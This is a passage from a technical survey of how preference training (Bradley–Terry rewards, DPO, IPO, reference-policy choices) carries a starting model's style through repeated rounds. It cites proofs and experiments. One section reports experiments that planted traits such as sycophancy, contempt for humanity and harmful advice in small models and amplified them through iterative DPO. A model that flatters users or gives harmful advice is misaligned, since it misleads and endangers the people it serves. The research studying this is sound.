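which means when c is above 20%. The balance between plain prose and lists makes no difference. A starting model that wrote 85% lists, 5% plain prose and 10% rambling prose would still lead to a reward that ranks plain prose first, given enough comparisons.

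In this example, the list gains because the starting model often rambles and the list beats rambling by a wide margin, not because lists are common. A starting model's frequent faults can determine which style looks good. If a model often repeats itself, very short answers could look best, even if raters prefer medium-length answers whenever neither answer is repetitive.

More comparisons in the same proportions would not correct the ranking. The developer could find the problem by checking the direct comparisons between A and B, where plain prose wins 60% of the time. Later models may ramble less, but developers who pool old and new comparisons, as Meta did for Llama 3's reward model, keep the earlier models' faults in the data.

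Adding near-duplicates to the pool has the same effect as changing the shares. Suppose a developer draws pairs at random from a pool of four plain answers, four lists and one rambling answer. Rambling makes up 11% of the pool, and plain answers come first. If the developer adds two paraphrases of the rambling answer, its share rises to 27% and lists come first. Halpern and colleagues warn that this is a particular risk with language models, which tend to write many versions of the same few answers. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors. It provably limits the effect of near-duplicates, but the developer must decide what counts as close, including whether a list and a paragraph with the same content are near-duplicates.

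### Which rankings survive a change in sampling

Chen and colleagues study how far one round of training can go wrong in this way. They prove their main results for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses raters' win rates directly and does not assume Bradley–Terry. With unlimited data, the IPO solution has the same form as the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, but with the Borda score in place of the reward:

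new probability of y ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(Borda(y) / β)

To isolate the effect of sampling, the researchers assume that the reference policy gives every answer the same probability.

They first show that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that the majority favorite ranks first. For any distribution a developer chooses in advance, they construct preferences under which the favorite doesn't rank first. With three equally common answers, the favorite in their construction beats each rival 58% of the time, while the runner-up beats the third answer 92% of the time. This is the same pattern as in the example above. When the third answer is rarer, the favorite's majority must be narrower for the construction to work. If the third answer has a 10% share, the favorite wins only 52.5% of the time. Faults that are rare in the data can therefore overturn only weak preferences in this way.

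If the developer can adapt the sampling to the preferences, some distribution always puts the majority favorite first. The proof uses a distribution that yields the favorite almost every time. Every other answer then mostly faces the favorite and usually loses, so its Borda score is below 0.5, while the favorite mostly ties with itself and scores about 0.5. But the developer has to know the favorite beforehand. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating win rates from earlier comparisons, but leave the method to future work. They also consider such sampling plausible because well-trained models tend to write better answers more often. This argument is weaker for style, since a model may use a style often only because it was common in the demonstrations. Sampling one answer almost all the time also leaves few comparisons that involve other answers, which matters when the data are limited.

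Even when the learned reward ranks the majority favorite first, it may not rank the other answers sensibly. Chen and colleagues construct preferences with a clear order from best to worst, yet the learned reward can rank the best answer anywhere except last, depending on how the compared answers are sampled. In another of their cases, no sampling distribution gives the correct order for all the answers.

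Sampling can't reverse the order if preferences are strongly transitive. Preferences are strongly transitive if, whenever i ranks above j and j above k, raters choose i over k at least as often as they choose i over j or j over k. A higher-ranked answer then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, so it does at least as well on average, whatever the mix of opponents. The three-answer example breaks this condition because A beats C only 55% of the time, and the condition requires at least 95%.

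Bradley–Terry preferences are always strongly transitive, but some strongly transitive preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry. For those, sampling can still change the gaps between scores. Chen and colleagues show that, under some further conditions, drawing higher-ranked answers more often widens the gaps in the IPO solution and makes the trained model's answers less varied. A similar effect can build up over many rounds. They also prove that the DPO solution is independent of sampling only if Bradley–Terry holds exactly.

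A developer could also fit a different kind of model to the comparisons. Munos and colleagues propose a preference model that takes both answers as input and predicts which one raters would choose. It doesn't have to give each answer a single score, so with enough data it can learn the 60%, 55% and 95% win rates under any mix of the three answers. They then train the language model to win against any competing model. Without a KL penalty, the language model in the example learns to write plain prose, because plain prose beats both alternatives. With limited data, the preference model can still be less accurate on pairs it has rarely seen.

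According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers instead record only the majority vote on each pair. With enough raters per pair, the recorded win rates in the example would all become 100%, and plain prose would come first however the answers were sampled. But it takes many votes for a 55% preference to produce a reliable majority. With three raters, plain prose would win the vote against rambling only 57% of the time, and the list would still come first once rambling exceeded about 26% of answers.

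### How far real preferences violate Bradley–Terry

How much these results matter in practice depends on how real preferences behave, and there is little evidence on this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out assumptions that would make the Bradley-Terry model true. Each answer has a fixed value, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the rater picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve, with the same spread for every pair.

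The last assumption seems doubtful for response style, since raters probably disagree more about lists and prose than about correct and incorrect spelling. But Bradley–Terry can be false without reversing the ranking. If the biases were normally distributed with the same spread for every pair, Bradley–Terry would be false, but preferences would still be strongly transitive, so sampling would change the scores but not their order.

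Disagreement between raters can cause larger violations. Munos and colleagues give an example with three raters, each of whom has a consistent ranking of three answers:

- Rater 1 ranks them third, first, second.
- Rater 2 ranks them second, third, first.
- Rater 3 ranks them first, second, third.

Two of the three raters prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. The group's preferences form a circle, so no set of scores can represent them. With equal sampling, all three answers have a Borda score of 0.5. If the second answer becomes more common at the expense of the other two equally, the first answer gets the highest score because it usually beats the second. Zhang and colleagues' surveys suggest that people disagree in ways that could produce such circles, since people in the same country often preferred answers with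 opposing values, but disagreement doesn't always produce a circle.

Chen and colleagues looked for circular preferences using HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people scored individual answers on several attributes. For each pair of answers to a prompt, they picked one attribute at random and converted the difference in scores into a win rate. After filtering, they had 118 sets of four answers with circular preferences and 4,924 with strongly transitive ones. These counts don't show how often raters' actual choices violate Bradley–Terry. Judging different pairs on different attributes can itself create circular preferences, and the two groups leave out preferences like those in the three-answer example, which have a clear order but aren't strongly transitive.

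Ordinary preference data can't easily settle the question, because each answer typically appears in just one comparison. A single choice can't show whether raters prefer one answer 55% or 95% of the time, let alone whether their preferences are circular. Sun and colleagues contrast this data with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models. At the time of their analysis, the site had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model.

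Reward models handle such sparse data by using features that many answers share. This lets them score new answers, but it breaks the condition that each answer has its own score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model based on a weighted sum of features can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit can get some of them wrong. The choice of which answers to sample can therefore affect the ranking even if Bradley–Terry describes the raters perfectly, because the reward model may be unable to represent the true scores. Shared features could also spread an effect between prompts. If lists look good on prompts where the starting model often rambles, the reward model may learn to favor lists on other prompts too.

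Some datasets fit Bradley–Terry by construction, but this doesn't make them independent of their source. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds exactly if one process writes all the chosen answers and another independently writes all the rejected ones. The correct score for an answer is then

log(probability among chosen answers / probability among rejected answers)

The Qwen3 pairs in Olmo 3's training data have roughly this form, with a larger model writing the chosen answers and a smaller one writing the rejected answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the larger model writes lists 60% of the time and the smaller one 20%. Among pairs with one list and one prose answer, the list is then the chosen answer 86% of the time. Training on these pairs rewards lists because the larger model writes more of them, whether or not raters would have preferred them.

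## How repeated rounds carry the starting style forward

Training on the learned reward changes the model, which then writes the candidate responses for the next round. Over many rounds, the starting style may fade, persist or displace other styles, depending in large part on the reference policy. Some developers use the starting model as the reference throughout, while others replace it with the latest model. These two choices can lead to very different results even with the same raters and rewards.

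### The formula for one update

For each prompt, training with a KL penalty looks for the model π that maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward of the model's answers, and the second is their KL divergence from the reference policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to π(y),

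r(y) − β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β

must therefore have the same value for every answer. Solving for log π(y) gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, and so

π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The constant only makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two answers:

π_new(A) / π_new(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The new odds between two answers are the old odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the difference in their rewards. The same rule applies to two styles if all answers within each style earn the same reward. The rule describes ideal training, in which the model can represent any set of probabilities and the reward model scores every answer.

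### Keeping or replacing the reference policy

Let π₀ be the starting model and r₁, r₂ and so on the rewards learned in each round. If the developer makes each new model the next reference policy, the second update multiplies the result of the first, and after T rounds

π_T ∝ π₀ × exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / β)

If the starting model stays in place as the reference policy, every round begins again from π₀:

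π_T ∝ π₀ × exp(r_T / β)

Only the latest reward appears in the second formula, so the effect doesn't build up from round to round.

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that T rounds with the same reward and a penalty of β, replacing the reference policy after each round, give the same model as a single round with a penalty of β/T. For example, ten rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one at β = 0.01. Each round's penalty limits only how far the model moves in that round, so a developer who looks only at β may underestimate how far the model has moved in total.

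Replacing the reference policy also preserves mistakes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy preferences distort one round's model, that model distorts the next round's objective. For example, if the reward model overrates lists by 0.1 in a single round, with β = 0.1, the odds of a list will be 2.7 times too high. A correct reward in the next round doesn't undo this, because the error is still in the sum of rewards. With a fixed reference policy, the next round's correct reward replaces the faulty one, but the starting model's habits return in full.

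### A better style that starts out rare

Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers are in plain paragraphs and the rest are lists, so the odds of plain paragraphs are 1 to 99. Raters slightly prefer plain paragraphs, and each round doubles the odds. With β = 0.1, doubling the odds requires a reward difference of only 0.07. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this difference means raters choose plain paragraphs over lists about 52% of the time.

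If the reference policy is replaced each round, the odds of a plain-paragraph answer are 32 to 99 after five rounds, which is 24% of answers. After six rounds, the number Meta ran for Llama 3, the share would be 39%. Plain paragraphs become the majority in the seventh round, and after ten rounds the odds are 1,024 to 99, or 91% of answers. If the starting model remained the reference policy, the share would stay at 2%.

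Starting with fewer plain paragraphs delays the change but doesn't prevent it. If they began at 0.01% instead of 1%, they would become the majority in the fourteenth round. A stronger preference makes the change much faster. If raters chose plain paragraphs 75% of the time, one ideal round at β = 0.1 would take them from 1% to more than 99%. Real training can stop well short of the ideal update, so these figures are more reliable for the direction of change than for its speed.

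Shu and colleagues prove that such a style also becomes easier to find. Suppose the developer draws four answers to a prompt in each of five rounds, and the odds of getting an answer in plain paragraphs double after each round. The chance that at least one of the 20 answers is in plain paragraphs is then about 70%, compared with 18% if all 20 came from the starting model. This assumes that the reward for plain paragraphs is already correct, perhaps because raters have seen them on other prompts.

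### Two styles that raters like equally

If two styles earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so their ratio never changes. A starting model that writes nine answers as lists for every one in plain paragraphs leads to a final model that does the same. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that weakening the penalty by lowering β doesn't change this, because β has no effect when the reward difference is zero. Replacing the reference policy doesn't help either.

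Two styles keep their starting odds only if their rewards are exactly equal. The same researchers note that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability when the penalty weight, β, is small. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A hundred rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect if each round's trained model becomes the next round's reference policy. A preference too slight for most raters to notice, or a slight reward model error that recurs in every round, could therefore eventually decide which style the model uses.

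### A style that never appears

An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because the update only multiplies probabilities. Shu and colleagues likewise point out that replacing the reference policy raises the probability of rare answers but can't create new ones.

Raters would almost certainly never see a style that appears once in a billion answers, so nothing in their choices would support even a first doubling of its odds, though 30 doublings would make it the majority. Meanwhile, the styles that raters do reward take up a growing share of answers.

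The reward model may still score a style that raters never compared highly if it shares features with answers they did compare. Otherwise, training longer on the same data doesn't help. Shu and colleagues calculate the exact minimum shortfall for a model that can only produce answers from a stored dataset. If the ideal model would give those answers a total probability of S, the restricted model falls short of the ideal by at least β log(1/S), however well the developer trains it.

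### Retraining on the answers people pick

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop without a KL penalty or a reward model. Its main example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four images per request. The user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged images go into a public dataset that can be used to train later models.

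In their mathematical version, the model draws K candidates and a person picks candidate x with probability proportional to exp(r(x)), which for two candidates is the Bradley–Terry model. Here r represents people's actual preferences, not a fitted reward. The next model learns to reproduce the picks and nothing else, so

p_new(x) = p_old(x) × H(x)

where H(x) is the average of K exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + the sum of exp(r) over K − 1 random competitors). H can't exceed K. With four candidates, a round can at most quadruple an answer's probability, so offering few candidates restrains the model in much the same way as a penalty. When K is very large, H is proportional to exp(r(x)), and t rounds have the same effect as one round of RLHF with β = 1/t.

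Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r), where r is the reward, keeps rising as long as the model's answers differ in reward. In the limit, the model gives only the highest-reward answers, in the same proportions relative to each other as at the start. Suppose three answers tie for the highest reward and the starting model writes them 8%, 1% and 1% of the time. The final model writes them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. The highest reward here is the highest that the starting model reaches, and the stronger form of the theorem requires the starting model to write these answers with positive probability.

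The team illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, such as planes and cats. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and a simulated chooser kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed a plane, planes dominated the output within ten rounds. In another experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. Although this reward wasn't designed to favor any class, the class proportions became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A preference for clear answers could similarly favor lists if raters found them easier to judge, although an image experiment can't show that this happens with text.

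If a share c of each training set consists of picks from the current model and the rest always comes from the starting model, every answer keeps at least 1 − c of its starting probability. With half the data from the starting model, a style that began at 98% of answers can't fall below 49%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) still rises above its starting value in such a loop. But if c is less than 1/K, the model's KL divergence from the starting model stays within a fixed limit. With four candidates and c = 10%, their bound implies that no answer can exceed 1.5 times its starting probability, so even an answer everyone prefers could not rise from 1% to more than 1.5%. In the image experiment, mixing in real images kept the classes roughly equal while the average reward rose and then leveled off. Mixing in old data therefore preserves variety, but it also preserves the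 starting style if that data comes from the starting model.

### When developers and users choose differently

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) extends this setup to two groups of choosers. The Owner, who represents the developer, picks among the current model's outputs, and the next model learns from those picks. The Public then picks among the next model's outputs, and its picks are added to the data. Each group has its own fixed scores for the outputs and chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule.

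If both sides have the same favorites, the paper's result matches that of Ferbach and colleagues, in which the limit is the starting distribution restricted to those favorites. If their favorites differ but overlap, then by the theorem only the shared favorites remain, again in their starting proportions.

When the Owner and the Public have no favorites in common, Falahati and colleagues state that the Owner decides which answers survive and the Public can only choose among them. This doesn't follow from the paper's update equations, in which the next model depends only on the current model and the Owner's scores. The Public's picks enter a dataset that the idealized update never uses. Under a literal reading of the equations, the Public has no influence, even among the Owner's favorites. The theorem about shared favorites would also fail, because answers that only the Owner likes best would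 survive.

The equations could instead be meant to feed the Public's picks into the next round. With many candidates per choice, each round then multiplies an answer's probability by exp(Owner's score + Public's score), and the answers with the highest total win. It makes no difference which side chooses first, because addition gives the same total in either order. An invented example shows how this departs from the stated result:

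| Answer | Owner's score | Public's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long list | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Short joke | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two plain paragraphs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The theorem as stated predicts that the long list survives, since it is the Owner's only favorite. If the picks feed back into later rounds, the answer with two plain paragraphs wins, although neither side ranks it first. This second reading still supports the theorem about shared favorites, because an answer that both sides rank first must have the highest total.

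Falahati and colleagues also ran the loop with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and gave the two sides different preferred sentence lengths. The average sentence length settled at around four words. But the paper gives the Owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so the result could reflect a compromise or the Owner's preference alone.

The paper's impossibility theorem is on firmer ground. It says that when the two sides have different sets of favorites, no loop of this kind can have all three of these properties:

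- Answers that only the Owner ranks first and answers that only the Public ranks first both keep a positive share.
- Swapping the two sides' preferences leaves the outcome unchanged.
- The outcome doesn't depend on the starting distribution.

When the picked answers are fed back into training and each pick is made from many candidates, the conflict is between the first and third properties. Suppose the long list and the short joke both survive. Their ratio after any number of rounds is their starting ratio multiplied by a factor that depends only on the scores. If the starting model had written twice as many long lists per short joke, the final ratio would also be twice as high, so a process that keeps both kinds of answer also keeps a trace of the starting model.

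The theorem assumes that picks from the models' own outputs eventually dominate the data, so it need not apply to a loop that keeps adding material from a fixed outside source. In Ferbach and colleagues' mixed loop, if c is below 1/K, changes to the current model alter the next training set too little to persist. Any first model then leads to the same result, which depends on the outside source.

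### When the reference policy is only partly replaced

Chen and colleagues analyze a loop that lies between a fixed and a fully replaced reference policy. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how closely the reference policy follows the current model, with 0 for a fixed reference and 1 for full replacement. Another number, λ, is the share of candidates that the current model writes, while a fixed source writes the rest. The reward is the Borda score, as in IPO. Chen and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty strength. With β as the penalty strength itself, their update is

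log π_next(y) = α log π_now(y) + (1 − α) log π_ref(y) + Borda(y) / β + constant

If this process settles, π_next and π_now are the same, and rearranging gives

π_final(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(Borda(y) / (β(1 − α)))

Partial replacement thus has the same long-run effect as a fixed reference policy with a weaker penalty, β(1 − α). It accumulates the equivalent of 1/(1 − α) rounds of reward and then stops. For a style that starts at 1% and gains a constant reward advantage large enough to double its odds in one round, the long-run shares are:

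| How closely the reference follows the current model (α) | Long-run share of the better style |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 91% |
| 1 | approaches 100% |

Chen and colleagues prove that the loop settles on a single final model, whatever model it begins with, if

α + λM / (2β) < 1

where M measures how far the win rates depart from 50%. (M is the largest factor by which the table of win rates, with 0.5 subtracted from each, can stretch a vector.) The guarantee covers any preferences, including circular ones, but it never covers a fully replaced reference policy. M can also grow with the number of possible answers. With four answers, a fixed reference policy and only on-policy candidates, any β above 0.75 is enough to satisfy the condition for every possible set of preferences, though a somewhat smaller β may do so too.

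The starting model can still affect the final model under this theorem. "Whatever model it begins with" refers to the model that writes the first candidates, but in practice the starting model is usually also the reference policy, which stays in the formula for the final model. Two developers with the same raters and different starting models can each satisfy the condition and still end up with different styles, because each keeps its own starting model as a fixed reference. If a fixed source writes some of the candidates, it also affects the result through the Borda scores.

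When the condition fails, the loop may never settle. Chen and colleagues study three answers with circular preferences, each beating the next with probability 0.5 + a. Equal shares are a natural balance, but the balance is unstable if

α² + a²λ² / (3β²) > 1

When one answer becomes common, the answer that beats it looks better and becomes common next. With 70% win rates, a fixed reference policy and on-policy candidates, this loop settles when β = 0.2 but keeps cycling when β = 0.1. With a fully replaced reference policy and at least some on-policy candidates, it never settles. The style that users see would then depend on the round at which the developer stopped.

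### Collapse onto one answer

A different problem arises when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that a higher-ranked answer does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. Chen and colleagues prove that the model ends up giving only the top answer if, in addition, each answer does strictly better than the next one down against at least one opponent and the developer fully replaces the reference policy. Even if only 52% of raters prefer plain paragraphs to lists, the final model writes only plain paragraphs, and the other 48% never get what they prefer.

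The proof multiplies each round's gain by λ, although the update contains no such factor. When λ is removed, the same collapse occurs even if every candidate comes from a fixed source. So the accumulation comes from replacing the reference policy and doesn't require on-policy sampling.

If α is below 1, every answer keeps some probability, but the top answer's share can still come close to 100%. Chen and colleagues give a lower bound on that share, but their conclusion that the outcome is largely insensitive to the reference policy is too strong. The bound leaves out the reference policy's log-odds, which a more detailed result in their appendix includes in full.

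Suppose there are two answers and raters prefer the first 70% of the time, with β = 0.1, α = 0.75 and half the candidates on-policy. Under the headline bound, the first answer's final probability must be at least 42%. But the update multiplies its starting odds by e⁸, or about 3,000, so if the reference policy writes that answer once in a million times, its final probability is only 0.3%. The bound is safe when the reference policy already favors the better answers, but it can fail when raters prefer an answer that the policy rarely writes, which is when the starting style matters most.

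Chen and colleagues also simulated the loop on the preferences they built from HelpSteer, with four answers to each prompt and 3,000 rounds. On the circular preferences, raising either α or λ/β made the shares swing more widely on average, though the size of the swings varied greatly between sets of preferences. On the strongly transitive ones, the same changes brought the final model's variety close to zero. The simulations applied the update formula directly rather than training a language model. Every run began with equal shares and used equal shares as the fixed part of the reference policy, so the results show how a loop concentrates the shares, but not whether a lopsided starting style lasts.

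### How the source of the candidates changes the result

If rewards are fixed in advance, their sum doesn't depend on the order of the rounds. Borda scores change with the mix of candidates, so the order can matter. In the earlier example, raters prefer plain prose to both lists and rambling prose. But if the starting model writes all three equally often, lists get the highest Borda score because they beat rambling prose by so much.

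Suppose the developer applies Chen and colleagues' update with β = 0.1 and fully replaces the reference policy each round. The share of lists then depends on who writes the candidates:

| Rounds completed | Lists, if the current model writes the candidates | Lists, if the starting model always writes them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 46% | 79% |
| 3 | 24% | 88% |

After one round, the results are the same whether the developer plans to collect new candidates from the current model or keep reusing those from the starting model. In both cases, the first round favors lists and removes most of the rambling. When the current model writes the next candidates, lists have few rambling answers to beat, and plain prose starts to win. By the third round, plain prose makes up 76% of answers. If the developer keeps reusing the starting model's candidates, the rambling in them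 continues to give lists an advantage, and eventually every answer is a list. Here on-policy data removes an effect of the starting model that more rounds on old data would make permanent.

### What has to hold for the starting style to disappear

These theorems conflict less than they appear to. They all assume that raters' preferences stay fixed, unlike models in which tastes shift with exposure. They differ mainly in whether raters have a single favorite answer and what happens to the reference policy. The starting style vanishes in the limit if raters strictly prefer one answer, the starting model can produce it, the learned reward keeps ranking it first, and the developer keeps replacing the reference policy. If several answers tie for first place instead, they keep their starting ratio in the limit. The theorem showing convergence from any first model is compatible with both results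 because it covers loops with a fixed reference policy.

More path dependence can therefore mean less homogenization across developers. If there is a strict favorite and the reference policy is replaced each round, developers with different starting models end up with the same answer. If there are ties or the reference policy is fixed, their models stay different, and each keeps more of its own starting style.

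In practice, developers run a finite number of imperfect rounds. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a guarantee for imperfect rounds in which the reference policy is replaced, but it applies to a mixture that picks one round's model at random for each answer. Developers normally release the last model, which could be worse than that mixture. The guarantee also compares the mixture with the best of several answers from the starting model, so it doesn't ensure progress toward a style that the starting model hardly ever produces.

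Shu and colleagues' guarantee for imperfect rounds has a similar gap. The chance of drawing a useful answer falls by at most the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and ideal models give to any set of answers. An error of one percentage point could therefore entirely remove a style with a 1% share, though it would hardly matter for one with a 20% share.

Random sampling can also eliminate a style that raters like as much as the alternative. Suppose raters like lists and plain paragraphs equally, 90% of the starting model's answers are lists, and each new model learns only from a limited number of its predecessor's answers. The share of lists moves up or down by chance in each round, but its expected value stays at 90%. If a style that drops out of the data can't return, one style eventually takes over, and lists have a 90% chance of being that style, the same as their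 starting share.

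## What experiments over several rounds have measured

The formulas for repeated updating imply that a starting style can fade, persist or take over, depending on what the labels reward and which model serves as the reference policy. Researchers have tested parts of this by training language models for several rounds. In most of these experiments, an automatic rule or another model supplied the labels, so the results are better evidence of how training behaves than of what people prefer.

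### Training a model to copy its predecessor

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, planted a trait in a model and then trained a series of models on one another's answers. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They used seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone they call "bliss", superstitious optimism about luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, a tendency to give harmful advice, and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. Bliss and optimism about luck are the closest to response style because they affect answers on almost any subject.

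To give a model a trait, the team fine-tuned it on a small set of examples that showed the trait. This seeded model then answered everyday requests for advice, and its answers became the training data for the next model. After each round, GPT-4o-mini scored answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100, once for the strength of the trait and once for coherence. The team counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

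The simplest version of the loop used supervised fine-tuning, without preferences. In each round the team started again from the original, unseeded model and trained it to imitate the latest answers, so the trait could survive only through the data. Perfect imitation would keep the trait at the same strength. In most runs it held steady or faded. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed roughly level, and in some runs the trait lasted at least 20 rounds.

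Amplification occurred with very small datasets, but it was fragile. The luck score climbed with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. The team then repeated settings in which a trait had grown. When they kept the seeded model and changed only the random draws in later rounds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the seeded model, it grew in 1 of 170. At least for hopelessness and sycophancy, part of that difference arose because the retrained model often failed to pick up the trait, which left nothing to amplify.

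The rates also varied by trait. With the original seeded model, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 runs and luck in none of 20. Hopelessness would be very unlikely to grow that often by chance alone, so some seeded models probably do tend to drift in one direction.

The same researchers tried the loop on free-form documents to imitate, on a small scale, pretraining on text from earlier models. A trait grew in 12 of 270 runs across four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models.

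As a trait grew, the model usually became less coherent. One model with a very high luck score mostly repeated emojis, and some hopeless models repeated apologies. Sycophantic models stayed fluent but came to rely on a stock formula of praise, "You're not just X, you're Y". Repeated training turned the attitude instilled by the seed data into a verbal habit.

### When DPO made the traits stronger

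Roe and colleagues got a very different result with DPO. They seeded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 100 pairs. Each later round used 40 to 160 pairs, in which the latest model wrote the chosen answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones. Training continued from the latest model, which also became the new reference policy.

Under this procedure, the luck and bliss scores rose round after round, and in some runs they reached an extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, while harmful advice hardly increased. In the luck experiment, every run with at least 80 pairs per round showed amplification. Amplification also occurred when the rejected answers came from the model from two rounds earlier instead of the original model.

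After the first rounds, the models scored about the same as the original on these traits, yet some later models showed them to an extreme degree. An initial tendency too small for the judge to detect was enough to cause this, because every later pair favored the model that had it.

The team then restarted each round from the original model, which also served as the reference policy. Most restarted runs showed no amplification. The exception used a large dataset of 600 pairs and a constant learning rate, and its luck score rose a little, then stopped rising after the second round.

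Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual training. But they found no significant growth when they repeatedly trained one model on its own documents without restarting. Growth therefore seems to require both continued training and rejected answers that push the model away from where it began.

Restarting may also protect a developer less if they train harder. Pukdee and colleagues' result, described earlier, implies that the ideal score for an answer here is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the latest model to its probability under the original.

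Suppose the latest model has twice the original's odds of giving a "lucky" answer, and all lucky answers are alike. With β = 0.4, one ideal round that restarts from the original model would raise the odds to 2^2.5 (about 5.7) times the original's. A round that continues from the latest model would raise them to 2^3.5 (about 11) times. The trait grows in both cases, but real training stopped far short of this ideal because each round made a single pass through a small dataset. A probable explanation is that each round moved the model only a short distance, and these moves added up when training continued from the latest model but were lost when it restarted from the original.

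The experiment always treated the latest model's answer as the chosen one, as if users reliably preferred whichever model was newest, and no person or judge compared the answers. In ordinary preference collection, both answers often come from the current model, and a trait grows only if raters pick the answer that shows more of it. Raters who liked a little optimism might reject an answer about golden threads and dancing fortunes. The experiment therefore shows how far a consistent preference can amplify a faint initial trait, but not that a starting style grows when raters are indifferent to it.

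### Losing variety among correct answers

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, measured variety over more rounds, though only in mathematics. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on either GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, or the harder MATH, then ran up to six rounds of DPO. In each round the current model wrote 10 or 50 solutions per problem. The chosen answers came from solutions with the right final answer, and the rejected answers came from those with a wrong one. The previous round's model served as the reference policy.

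The team measured how varied the solutions were in two ways. They counted distinct n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words. They also used Sentence-BERT, a model that converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Solutions count as more varied when their embeddings are further apart.

With the ordinary procedure, variety fell from round to round while accuracy on GSM8K rose by 10 to 12 points. The chance of getting at least one correct solution in 50 attempts stayed about the same, which suggests that training mostly raised the probability of solutions the model could already write. Variety among correct solutions fell most on the easiest group of problems, by 43.8%, compared with 19.7% on the hardest.

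This result does not fit the ideal formula well, because answers with equal rewards should keep their starting proportions. The labels did not distinguish between correct solutions, yet variety among those solutions fell. Real DPO training can therefore narrow a model's habits even where the labels don't favor one over another. By the same mechanism, a starting model's most common style could displace others that raters like just as much, although this experiment did not measure style.

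Qin and colleagues prevented the loss of variety by keeping solutions from all earlier rounds and choosing a varied subset for training. On GSM8K with 50 solutions per problem, correct solutions had an n-gram score of 0.448 with this method and 0.309 with the ordinary procedure. Accuracy was about the same (72.2% and 71.8%). Keeping the old solutions without selecting for variety had mixed effects.

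The old solutions also provided variety that later models no longer supplied easily. The team compared two ways of enlarging the pool from 10 solutions per problem in the first round to 60 in the sixth, and selected for variety in both. Reusing old solutions preserved more variety than drawing additional ones from the current model, even though it required only 60 new solutions per problem over the six rounds instead of 210. Meta's repair of Llama 2's rhyming is consistent with this result, since it also relied on answers from earlier versions.

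### When a third round makes answers worse

Further rounds can lower quality as well as variety. The experiments in *TPMM-DPO* ran three rounds of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. After the first round, the current model wrote the candidates and a reward model labeled them. The researchers then deliberately reversed some of the labels. GPT-4.1-nano judged how often each model's answers beat those of the model before DPO:

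| Round | No labels reversed | 10% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2% | 56.8% | 53.0% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 61.5% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 63.9% | 59.7% | 53.2% |

With clean labels the model was still improving in the third round, so repetition alone doesn't explain the decline. Reversing 10% of labels at random weakens a preference on average but doesn't change its direction, so with unlimited data it would only slow the improvement. The decline suggests that the model was learning from individual wrong labels and that updating the reference policy preserved those mistakes.

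Replacing the reference policy with a weighted average of all the models so far raised the third-round win rate to 68.4% with 10% of labels reversed and to 70.8% with clean labels. These figures measure quality as rated by one automatic judge, and a model could keep or lose its original style at any of these win rates. However, when the previous model alone served as the reference, the score in a separate comparison that corrected for answer length also fell, from 28.7% in the second round to 23.4% in the third.

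### Answers that grew longer

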